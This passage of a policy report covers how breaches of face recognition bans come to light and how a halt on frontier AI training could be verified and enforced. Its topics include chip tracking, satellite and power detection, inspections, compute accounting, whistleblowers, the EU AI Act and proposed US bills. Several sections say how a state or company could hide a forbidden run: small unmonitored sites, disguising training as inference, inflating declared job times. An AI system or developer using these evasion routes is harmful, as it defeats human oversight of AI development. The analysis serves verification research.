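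Public records requests exposed breaches fairly quickly once somebody made them. In New Orleans, the Post published its story about three months after its first request. Most of the two-year delay came before that request, even though Project NOLA had been posting about its arrests on Facebook. Records requests also depend on the police to answer them, and, as Wollenweber found, the police may stop answering.

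A court case can reveal a face recognition search that nobody was looking for, but only if someone mentions it. In most places, prosecutors do not have to tell defendants that software identified them, because police present the match as a lead and not as evidence. In Miami, police wrote in arrest reports only that they had identified protesters by "investigative means", and defence lawyers learned about the face recognition from journalists.

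Oversight bodies should be able to find breaches without waiting for a tip, but San Francisco has not given any body that job. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), an audit by the San Francisco Controller's Office, found that nobody monitors how departments handle complaints about surveillance or whether they publish the required reports. Unless a department reports a complaint itself, the Board of Supervisors and the public have no way of knowing about it. The auditors concluded that the city "may never become aware" of some breaches. One full-time employee administers San Francisco's surveillance ordinance. San Jose has four full-time employees and one part-time employee working on privacy and AI, and its privacy office has checked the access logs of the police's gunshot detectors and number plate readers.

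Checking logs could reveal a search that nobody had complained about, but only if the city can inspect the system used for the search. An auditor in Austin would have found nothing in the city's own logs about searches that Leander ran. In December 2024, San Francisco's supervisors also changed the city's routine reports from yearly to every two years.

Lawsuits over wrongful arrests have publicised face recognition's errors more than they have exposed breaches of bans. By May 2024, at least seven people in the United States had sued after police wrongly arrested them with the help of face recognition. They sued only after the charges against them had been dismissed, so even when a lawsuit does expose a breach, it does so slowly. None of the practices in the table came to light this way. To bring such a case, a person has to learn that software picked them out, and the disclosure rules often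 prevent that.

### Why some breaches surface and others don't

One advantage of use bans is that the police usually have to involve outsiders before they gain much from a forbidden use. Officers stop someone in the street, ask a neighbouring force for help, rely on the owner of a camera or bring a case to court. Any of these outsiders may have a document to release or a reason to complain. In San Francisco, anyone affected by a proven violation can also sue the city if it fails to correct the problem within 30 days of a written notice, which gives watchdog groups another reason to look for breaches. Matt Dorsey, a city supervisor, sees this as a defect, and complained in The Voice of San Francisco that lawsuits over "bogus alleged violations" had cost taxpayers hundreds of thousands of dollars.

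Repetition also makes discovery more likely. Face recognition is useful to a police force mainly if officers can keep using it, and each use is another chance for somebody to notice. Suppose every forbidden search independently has a 2% chance of becoming public. After 34 searches, the chance that at least one had come out would be about 50%, and after 100, about 87%. In practice the chances are not independent, because if officers habitually left face recognition out of their reports, that would hide all of their searches.

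The advantage is smallest for the people who have the least contact with the police. Someone who is scanned by a camera but not matched never finds out, and so cannot complain.

The known breaches are therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how many more there are. If half of Austin's forbidden searches came to light, the 13 known cases would imply about 26 in total. If only one in ten did, there would have been about 130. It is impossible to tell from the known cases which estimate is closer, because they are the ones that left emails, reached a courtroom or attracted a persistent journalist. For the same reason, a lack of known breaches in a city with a ban is weak evidence that its police obey it. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, counted 21 cities with such bans in 2024, and the Post's evidence of forbidden searches came from two of them.

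Auditors could get a better estimate by randomly sampling searches from the agencies that run them and checking who requested each one. The sample would include failed searches as well as successful ones. But those agencies, such as the Leander police and the Northern California fusion centre, do not answer to the cities that passed the bans.

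## How breaches of a training halt could be detected

Police who break a ban on face recognition usually involve someone outside their department, such as a suspect, a defence lawyer or another police force. A training run has no suspect or defendant, and its product is a file, so a developer that broke a training halt could keep everything inside the company. If the developer never released the model, outsiders might see no sign of the breach.

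A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, buildings with enough power and cooling for them, and people who know how to train frontier models, all of which are hard to hide. Proposals for verification, or checking that another party is keeping an agreement, rely on one or more of these. Nobody has tried them on a binding halt, because there has never been one. The evidence on whether they would work comes from small tests, engineering estimates and experience in other fields.

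Scher and Thiergart list dozens of possible checks in their survey and want them to work even against a government that spends billions of dollars on evasion. They aim to make a violation several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. If it took 100 times as long, a 90-day run would take almost 25 years. They think weaker checks could still be useful, especially in combination. A private company would be easier to catch, since its own government could search its offices and question its staff.

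### The size of a forbidden run

Suppose a halt forbids training runs above 10^26 operations and somebody secretly carries one out in 90 days. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second completes about 3.1 × 10^21 in that time, so the run needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including a share of the server's power, the chips draw about 45 megawatts. If better methods make training six times as efficient, about 5,400 chips and 7.5 megawatts are enough.

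The chip in this example is roughly an Nvidia H100, released in 2022. Analysts measure newer chips in "H100-equivalents", each equal to the peak performance of one H100, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Newer chips do more work for the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that SpaceX's site in Memphis has 1,112,000 H100-equivalents on 946 megawatts, or about 0.85 kilowatts each. The table repeats the calculation with that figure.

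| Assumptions | H100-equivalents needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Today's methods, older chips | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| Methods six times as efficient, older chips | 5,400 | 7.5 megawatts |
| Today's methods, current chips | 32,000 | 27 megawatts |
| Methods six times as efficient, current chips | 5,400 | 4.6 megawatts |

Each chip at Colossus 2 does the work of about two and a half H100s, so the last run in the table would take only about 2,100 Colossus 2 chips. A run that lasted a year instead of 90 days would need about a quarter as many chips and a quarter of the power.

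In September 2026, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts, as the largest operating AI data centre. By November, the site Anthropic and Amazon share at New Carlisle had overtaken it, at about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The first run in the table would use less than 5% of Colossus 2's power capacity, and the last would use less than 0.5%.

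Monitoring only the largest sites would therefore miss a run at a much smaller one. Monitoring only from outside could also miss a run inside a monitored site. Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so a site estimated at 946 megawatts could really have 700 or 1,300. Such an estimate is too imprecise to show that 45 megawatts were being used for a forbidden run. A run using all of Colossus 2 at the efficiency assumed above would pass 10^26 operations in under three days, so even monthly on-site inspections might miss it.

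The gap between the largest site's computing capacity and what a forbidden training run needs is likely to widen. Epoch AI reports that the record for capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. If better methods also cut the computing needed for a given run to a sixth each year, the share of the largest site that the run needs will fall about twentyfold a year. A halt might slow both trends, but only if it restricted research or construction as well as training.

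The size of the run also depends on the limit negotiators choose. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing agreements on AI. Four of them cap training compute, at levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. By the arithmetic for older chips, a run at the cap would need anywhere from about 320 chips drawing 0.45 megawatts to about 320,000 chips drawing 450 megawatts.

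Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations has made people more worried about small sites. backslashN called it really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because unmonitored data centres may soon be able to train dangerous models, or may already be able to. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, and guessed that matching Anthropic's strongest models might still take 10^26 operations or more, even with the better methods that became available in 2026. If that guess is right, the first and third rows of the table describe the present, and the other two describe what a halt might face after a year.

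### Satellite images and electricity records

A data centre turns nearly all of its electricity into heat, so analysts trying to find one usually look for its cooling equipment. Epoch AI finds candidate sites through company announcements, news reports and social media, then examines satellite images, building permits and sometimes drone or thermal images. In images of Colossus 2 from September 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts of computing. That is close to the 210 megawatts that SpaceX gives in a securities filing for the first group of chips there.

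Koopmanschap and Barten of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although its building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Such equipment is unusual on a building that small, since only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Smaller data centres are harder to identify, because a one-megawatt site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 0.1-megawatt site fits inside a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside.

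There is little evidence for the 10-megawatt figure. It comes mainly from one test of image-recognition software, which found every data centre above that size and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better than the software, but a government could make a building harder to detect by disguising it. If the figure is roughly right, analysts should be able to find a site built for either of the two runs in the table that use today's methods, but not a site built for either of the two that use better methods.

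Electricity records offer a second way to look for data centres, which use a lot of power day and night, while most offices and shops use much less after closing. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, a manageable number to investigate. For sites above a tenth of a megawatt, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary businesses in the United States alone draw about as much power as the smallest of these. Investigators also need the utility's cooperation, and a site that generates its own electricity may hardly appear in the utility's records.

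Both methods are available now, and satellites have the great advantage of not requiring anyone to grant access. Neither method can show what the chips in a building are doing, and they can't always show whether the chips are AI chips.

### Tracking and counting chips

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, because many data centres have no AI chips and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites. Chip production is also highly concentrated. Fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced chips, one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest features, and three companies make the fast memory they need.

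Under a chip-tracking system, manufacturers would report every AI chip they made, and owners would register each chip's location and report every sale or move. Inspectors could compare the records of the factory, the seller and the buyer, and look for chips that one party recorded sending but no other party recorded receiving. Scher and Thiergart estimate that regulators could set up a register of owners and locations in less than a year.

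The weak point is the chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that there are about 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only about 15% of the total, partly because it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. A million chips as fast as the one in the illustration would be enough for about 30 forbidden runs at once. This is a rough upper limit on what somebody could have hidden, and does not show that anyone has hidden chips.

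If inspectors tracked all new chips, the number of untracked chips would stop growing, so the search for hidden sites would matter most at the start of the agreement. Secret chip factories are not a serious worry in the next few years, because a plant that can make frontier chips is too large and complex to build covertly.

### Inspectors on site

A register is reliable only if its declarations are accurate, so inspectors have to visit the declared sites and check that the chips are there. They would not need to check every chip. Suppose an owner has declared 100,000 chips and secretly moved 5,000 of them elsewhere, almost enough for the smaller of the runs on older chips. If an inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, there is about a 95% chance that at least one is missing.

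The chip count is accurate only for the day of the visit. To keep chips from leaving afterwards, inspectors could install cameras inside the building and check everything that passes through its doors, as they have done under nuclear arms treaties. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such checkpoints could be ready within two years. The technology is ordinary, but the checks would be politically difficult because a government would have to let foreigners watch buildings that contain some of its most valuable secrets. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how far past cooperation between the two countries could serve as a model for such checks.

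Moving AI chips into fewer buildings would make a halt easier to monitor, since each building needs its own cameras and guards. Companies could still own the chips, and they could use them remotely as cloud computing customers already do.

Inspection works best when the rule is simple. If all the chips in a building are supposed to be switched off, an inspector can confirm it with a power meter. If the owner may use them for some things and not others, the inspector has to find out what they are being used for as well as count them.

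### Devices that record or limit what chips do

A chip could report its location. Several servers around the world would send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key stored inside it, to prove that no other chip had replied in its place. Anyone who extracted the key could use it to sign replies from a different chip. Some chips, including the H100, already contain such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand a well-resourced state. They expect a dependable system to take two to four years.

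Other devices would record what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares three places to put them. Security features inside the chip can reveal the most, because they can log the running program and the data in memory, but both sides would have to trust whoever designed and made the chip. A network tap, which copies the data passing between chips, can be added to an existing data centre, and each side can inspect it before it is installed. Sensors such as power meters are simpler still, but they show only how heavily the chips are being used.

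Breaches could also be detected at the connection between a data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence there of everything that enters or leaves a cluster of chips, which avoids putting a device on each chip. An inspector could later use that evidence to check what the owner had declared. The method would not help with clusters the owner had not declared.

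Some devices could limit what chips do as well as record it. A small secure processor, sealed in a box with the AI chip, would control which other chips it could communicate with, or disable it when a licence expired. If anyone opened the box, the AI chip would destroy itself. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, though manufacturing enough boxes might take another year.

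None of this is ready for use against a hostile state. Baker and colleagues expect that people will be able to circumvent the devices until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems. One is how to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design and has no hidden backdoor. Rivals would have to solve this together, since neither would accept a device that only the other could check.

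### Telling training from ordinary use

Most proposed halts would let existing models keep running, so inspectors would need a way to tell whether a chip is training a model or running one.

When a model answers a question, its weights stay fixed, so each group of chips can serve its own customers and hardly needs to communicate with the others. In a large pretraining run, each group processes different examples, and the groups have to exchange enormous amounts of data to keep combining the changes those examples make to the weights.

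Scher and Thiergart think this difference offers one of the more promising ways to police a halt. Technicians would divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. Inspectors could check the cables through visits and cameras, without needing to see the company's code.

Suppose a model has 500 billion weights and each takes two bytes. The pods would have to share about a terabyte of changes at every step of training. Over a connection that carries one megabyte a second, which is plenty for text, one step would take more than 11 days, and a training run has thousands of steps. Methods that share less data, or share it less often, would reduce the delay, so the limit needs a wide margin. The limit would also hinder some legitimate work, such as generating video.

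A single pod of 128 chips could still train a model on its own, but at the speed assumed earlier it would need about 62 years to reach 10^26 operations. That is about 250 times as long as the 90-day run, a slowdown that meets Scher and Thiergart's target. After two years of sixfold annual improvements, however, the pod could train an equally capable model in less than two years.

Post-training is a bigger problem because it takes less compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and other researchers, would forbid post-training above 10^23 operations. One pod could pass that limit in just over three weeks without exchanging data with other pods. Reinforcement learning also looks much like serving customers, because it consists largely of running the model on practice tasks. Slow connections between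 pods would therefore help to stop the next big pretraining run, but they could do little to stop the post-training that produced much of the recent progress.

Inspectors could also try to recognise training from how much power the chips draw or how busy their circuits are. A state could probably disguise training as ordinary use if it accepted some loss of speed. Evasion would be harder if inspectors first read a permitted program's code while measuring the power it drew, then watched only for departures from that pattern. The company would have to let them read the code, and they would presumably have to repeat the process whenever the program changed.

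### Recomputing samples of declared work

A more direct check is to ask the owner what the chips did and then repeat some of the computation. The data centre would keep a register of every job, with the code, the data and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors would rerun a few randomly chosen stretches, each starting from one saved copy, and check whether the result matched the next. If it did, the job very probably happened as declared.

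Inspectors would also have to check whether the owner had declared everything. They would add up the working time of all the chips and subtract the time used by jobs they had confirmed, a method known as compute accounting. Suppose a data centre runs 100,000 of the older chips for 90 days. It has 216 million chip-hours available, and a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million of them, or 32%. If inspectors can confirm how more than 68% of the chip-hours were used, too few remain for the forbidden run. If training methods become six times as efficient, the run takes only about 5% of the chip-hours, and inspectors have to account for 95%.

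An owner could hide a banned training run by declaring real jobs but exaggerating how long they took. To catch this, inspectors need to know how quickly a well-run data centre could have done the same work, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Repeating a job exactly is also hard because small differences in the order of calculations can change the results.

The main obstacle is where to do the recomputing, because the inspectors would need the company's code and weights, which a government may guard as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues suggest using small computing clusters that both sides help to secure, which could take in a lot of information but output only a verdict. Nobody has yet built one that rival powers would trust. In a modest start on a related problem, the UK's AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic that used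 security features in existing chips to test a model confidentially.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Many people have to know something about a large training run, including the researchers, the technicians who maintain the cooling, the people who sell the hardware and the officials who approve the spending. Any of them could report it, and inspectors could interview them separately and compare their accounts. These methods require no new technology and work for hidden sites as well as declared ones.

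The chance that someone reports a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If 200 people know and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. With 20 people, the chance is 18%. But people do not act independently, and a government could choose loyal staff and threaten their families. Baker and colleagues therefore rate the effectiveness of both interviews and whistleblowing as unclear.

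Governments can make it more likely that someone reports a breach. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial misconduct 10–30% of the penalties it collects. It has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A government could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher is less hopeful about lie detectors, which scientists do not consider reliable for screening, although even a weak signal might prompt a closer look.

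Police could pose as sellers of unregistered chips to catch private buyers. The draft treaty acknowledges that this probably wouldn't work against government-run projects. To detect those, intelligence agencies would have to rely on informants and intercepted messages, as they do with secret weapons programmes. Such evidence is hard to share with other governments without revealing its source.

### Research on a handful of chips

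A halt that restricts only training lets researchers keep developing better methods, so some proposals would restrict research too. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, examines how inspectors could check compliance with limits on research. The paper lists 28 mechanisms and leaves open which research a treaty should forbid.

Research is much harder to detect than training. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind two published models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half were developed with the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips. By the figures used above, eight chips draw about 11 kilowatts, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The rest took more, and many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Researchers who wanted to be sure of an idea would eventually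 need more chips, which would make them easier to notice.

Somebody who had secretly found a better training method would probably want to use it at the large data centres that inspectors already monitor, because most of the chips are there. If inspectors reviewed the code of every permitted training run for new methods, they could prevent the results of covert research from being used at scale, even if they never found the researchers. This would not stop a government from using such a method in its own hidden data centre.

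Scher prefers automated checks inside known AI companies. Software would scan a company's code and experiment records and report only whether it had found forbidden work, which would protect trade secrets. The software would have to be able to detect disguised research, and inspectors would have to confirm that it had scanned all the code. Outsiders could also test a company's models repeatedly. If the models kept improving when neither compute nor methods were supposed to change, the improvement would need an explanation.

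Making the research illegal might achieve more than any of these checks. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. The guess is speculative and depends on how credible enforcement is.

Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can now advance the frontier of AI, few enough for governments to know who most of them are. But AI systems may soon do most of the research. Declared research might then become easier to check, because companies and courts would object less to constant monitoring of software than of employees. A secret project, however, would need few people who could reveal it, and only enough chips to run the models. Scher considers hidden data centres the most difficult challenge, and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are the most promising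 ways to find them.

### Combining the checks

Baker and colleagues, who drew on published work and 18 interviews with experts, divide verification into several tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work happened as declared, that it followed the rules, that the known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. Somebody who wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden sites, a cheat would use a hidden site and face a 30% chance of being caught.

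One proposed remedy is to cover every task with six independent layers of detection: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors outside the chips, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. In principle, each layer could be sufficient alone. Satellite images are only a supplement. If each layer had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, all six together would have about a 98% chance. The three that depend on people would have about an 88% chance, and these are the only ones that governments could use soon. The real figure for those three is probably lower, because tight secrecy and loyal staff would weaken all of them at once.

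The three kinds of device would mostly help with declared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared methods at different scales and concluded that, as forbidden runs get smaller, searching for hidden sites is the first method to become impractical. Baker and colleagues also doubt that verification can hold a fixed limit forever. They think it could keep the newest capabilities under oversight long enough for people to prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Governments could gain more time by restricting chip production or large experiments.

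Perrigo (2026) reported in August, in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, that a small group of engineers was working on the necessary technology. Until it is ready, a halt would have to rely on cruder methods. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on means such as inspectors and satellites. Inspectors can check a shutdown at a known site fairly easily, because chips that are switched off draw no power and give off no heat. But a shutdown would cut off customers of existing models.

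## Stopping and punishing a breach

Finding a breach achieves little unless an authority is able and willing to stop it. Europe and the United States have authorities that can enforce bans on AI uses, but they have been slow to act. Governments have some power over the release of a finished model but very little over the training run that produces it. Delay also matters more with training, because once the run is finished, the model already exists.

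### Enforcing the European prohibitions

The AI Act's prohibitions, including the one on live face recognition by police, applied from 2 February 2025. The rules for enforcing them applied only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). In the 18 months between, people who objected to a forbidden use had to rely on data protection law, national courts or the Commission's general power to sue a member state.

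National governments were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act, which they had to do by 2 August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, reported that by March 2026 the European Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states. Countries missing from the list may have had an authority, but in May the Commission said that governments were still designating them.

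Enforcement of the EU's AI Act is now split between three kinds of authority, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office covers systems offered by the company that made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. National authorities cover everything else, including face recognition by the police. The AI Office's online complaint tool takes only complaints about the companies it supervises, so someone whom the police scanned in the street would have to complain to a national authority.

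Article 99 of the Act sets the maximum fine for a prohibited practice at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever is lower. The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €700 million.

These figures are much less relevant to the ban on live face recognition, because that ban applies only to law enforcement. The Act lets each member state decide whether and how much to fine its own public bodies, and it caps fines on the EU's own institutions for prohibited practices at €1.5 million. A police force has no turnover, and fining one mostly moves money between public budgets. An order to stop using the system would probably matter more to a police force than a fine, but a national authority would have to issue it to its own country's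 police.

### Hungary's Pride marches

Hungary tested the prohibition about six weeks after it began to apply. On 18 March 2025, the Hungarian parliament changed the law on public assemblies to ban Pride marches. People who defied the ban risked a fine of 200,000 forints, about €500, and the police could use face recognition to identify them. According to Zsiros's Euronews article, *Hungary's Gay Pride surveillance would breach the EU's AI Act*, the police send a request to a state forensic institute, where software searches a database of photographs from identity cards and driving licences.

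None of the Act's exceptions could easily justify such a search. The exception for suspects requires an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years, but marchers risked only a fine. Even organisers faced at most a year in prison, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*. The dispute was therefore about whether the searches were "real-time".

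Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act through Parliament, told Euronews that the plan was illegal. A Commission spokesperson said its legality depended on whether the police ran the software live or after the event. The Act's separate conditions for searches of recordings were not yet in force, and the EU has since postponed its main rules for this class of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

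Campaigners argued that the new law allowed searches fast enough to count as live. In EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025), the European Center for Not-for-profit Law said that police could film people, identify them automatically and investigate them on the spot. The Commission's test of whether people have probably left the place gives this argument some support, because a march can last for hours and even an hour-long search might count as live. Whether a search counted would depend on how quickly the forensic institute replied, which marchers had no way of knowing.

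Nearly 50 human rights and digital rights groups asked the Commission to act before Budapest Pride in June 2025. The march went ahead as a city government event, with record attendance, and police later said they would take no action against attendees. The Pride march in Pécs on 4 October had no such protection and became the first event to fall fully under the new rules. The police banned it and Hungary's highest court upheld the ban, but participants marched anyway.

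Before the Pécs march, three organisations asked the Commission to open an infringement procedure against Hungary. The Commission begins such a procedure by sending the government formal warnings. It can then take the government to the Court of Justice of the EU, which can eventually impose fines. This can take years. In 2021 Hungary adopted the "child protection" law on which the Pride bans were based, and by June 2025 the case against that law had only reached an adviser's opinion to the court. The organisations therefore also wanted the Commission to ask the court for interim measures, which would suspend the rules until judgment. In mid-October 2025 they were still complaining about the Commission's silence.

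Hungary's new government, led by Péter Magyar, took office in May 2026 (Lavers 2026, *Hungarian lawmakers approve bill to remove anti-LGBTQ provisions from ‘child protection’ law*), and people marched in Budapest Pride again on 27 June. On 13 October, parliament removed the restrictions on LGBTQ "propaganda" from the 2021 law. AFP called this the first significant step under Magyar towards lifting restrictions on LGBTQ people, according to Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026). While the reform was under way, Human Rights Watch welcomed it but called the job unfinished in *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LGBT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026).

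Repealing the grounds for banning a march leaves in place the power to scan the marchers, because the 2025 amendments put that power in other acts. EDRi warned that it extended to minor offences such as jaywalking. A future government that found a new reason to ban a march could use the scanning power again unless parliament repealed it too.

### Remedies in the United States

American cities rely more on lawsuits than on regulators. In San Francisco, people affected by an uncorrected violation can ask a court to order the city to comply. Such an order can end a continuing practice, but it would do little about the searches that San Francisco officers asked other agencies to run, because those ended long before the public learned of them.

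Portland's rule for private businesses gives people a stronger reason to sue. Someone injured by a violation can claim their losses or $1,000 for each day it lasted, whichever is greater. A shop that scanned its customers' faces for 30 days could owe a single customer $30,000.

The federal moratorium bill would add a different remedy by barring the federal government from using unlawfully obtained information in investigations as well as court proceedings. Police usually use a match only as a lead, so a rule that only kept matches out of trials would change little.

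A US regulator has penalized a company for misusing face recognition without relying on a ban. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, announced a settlement that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. No federal law banned shops from scanning customers' faces, so the FTC relied on its general power against unfair business practices and on an earlier order that required Rite Aid to protect personal data.

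According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid used the software in hundreds of shops from 2012 to 2020 to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The software produced thousands of false matches, partly because many stored images were of poor quality. Staff followed customers, searched them or accused them of theft in front of their families, and once stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

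Rite Aid had to delete the images and any models or algorithms developed from them, and tell other companies that had received them to do the same. The FTC had also used this remedy in 2021, when it made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete face recognition models trained on its users' pictures. Regulators can therefore already order a company to destroy a trained model, at least when the company built it with data it had misused.

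The Rite Aid order came more than three years after the company stopped using the software. It imposed no fine and did not bar suppliers from selling face recognition to other shops. Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, so for most of its five years the ban applies to a company with no shops.

### Powers over finished models

The EU has the broadest existing powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce the model's risks. In serious cases it can restrict the model's sale or have the developer withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion.

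Wilson Sonsini notes that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials and a developer discuss whether the company is meeting its duties. If the talks fail, the office turns to its formal powers. This approach may work well for incomplete paperwork, but it would be poorly suited to stopping a training run due to finish within a week. Much of the process will be invisible to outsiders.

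A recall also comes at the wrong stage for that purpose. It removes a model from the European market, but the developer keeps the weights and may be able to use the model elsewhere. The developer may also have broken no rule by training the model, since the Act sets no limit on training.

US practice has also concentrated on release. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes how the company instead launched it as a limited preview for a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The arrangement worked because OpenAI agreed to it, and it affected who could use the model, not whether OpenAI could train it.

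Courts could in principle go further, for instance by granting the order that Florida has sought against OpenAI's development of new models. American courts usually require anyone who wants an order before trial to show that they will probably win and that waiting would cause harm that money could not repair. A dangerous model fits the second requirement well, but it is difficult to prove before a training run that the resulting model would be dangerous, and the run may be over by the time the plaintiff has proof.

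### Proposed powers to block training

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills before the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, but none is law.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would turn the informal practice of 2026 into a legal duty. Independent organisations would test the models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent testers but has no binding federal safety standards.

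The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with the pace of development. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a discussion draft of it on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

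This would be a real power to restrict development, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. If training methods improved sixfold a year, the rate used earlier, developers would by then need only about a fifteenth of the computing power to build an equally capable model. The power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the government could use it when a model poses "a serious and immediate danger". Officials would have to recognise that danger in time without the rest of the system, which would not yet be in place.

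A separate bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran concerns AI systems that are already running, so it is closer to stopping a use of AI than to stopping its development. It would let the government respond to an incident in proportion to its severity, from slowing a system down to shutting it down completely, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Developers would also have to preserve records for investigators.

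An important difference between such proposals is who bears the burden of proof. Under a licensing system, a model stays unreleased until its developer gets approval, so a slow or undecided regulator delays the release. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that a bill Anthropic circulated in October 2026 put the burden on the government, which could have blocked a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Delay under that bill would have favoured release. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was.

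In November, Amodei went further with an outline for legislation that would let the government block risky training and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Unlike a power over release, a power to block training would be useful before or during a run. But officials would have to judge a model that did not yet exist, using the developer's plans and tests on earlier models.

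### Enforcement under the draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty by Scher and other researchers, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would control exports of AI chips and the equipment for making them, and use sanctions and visa bans to pressure governments that broke the treaty. If that failed, it would "disrupt [artificial superintelligence] development".

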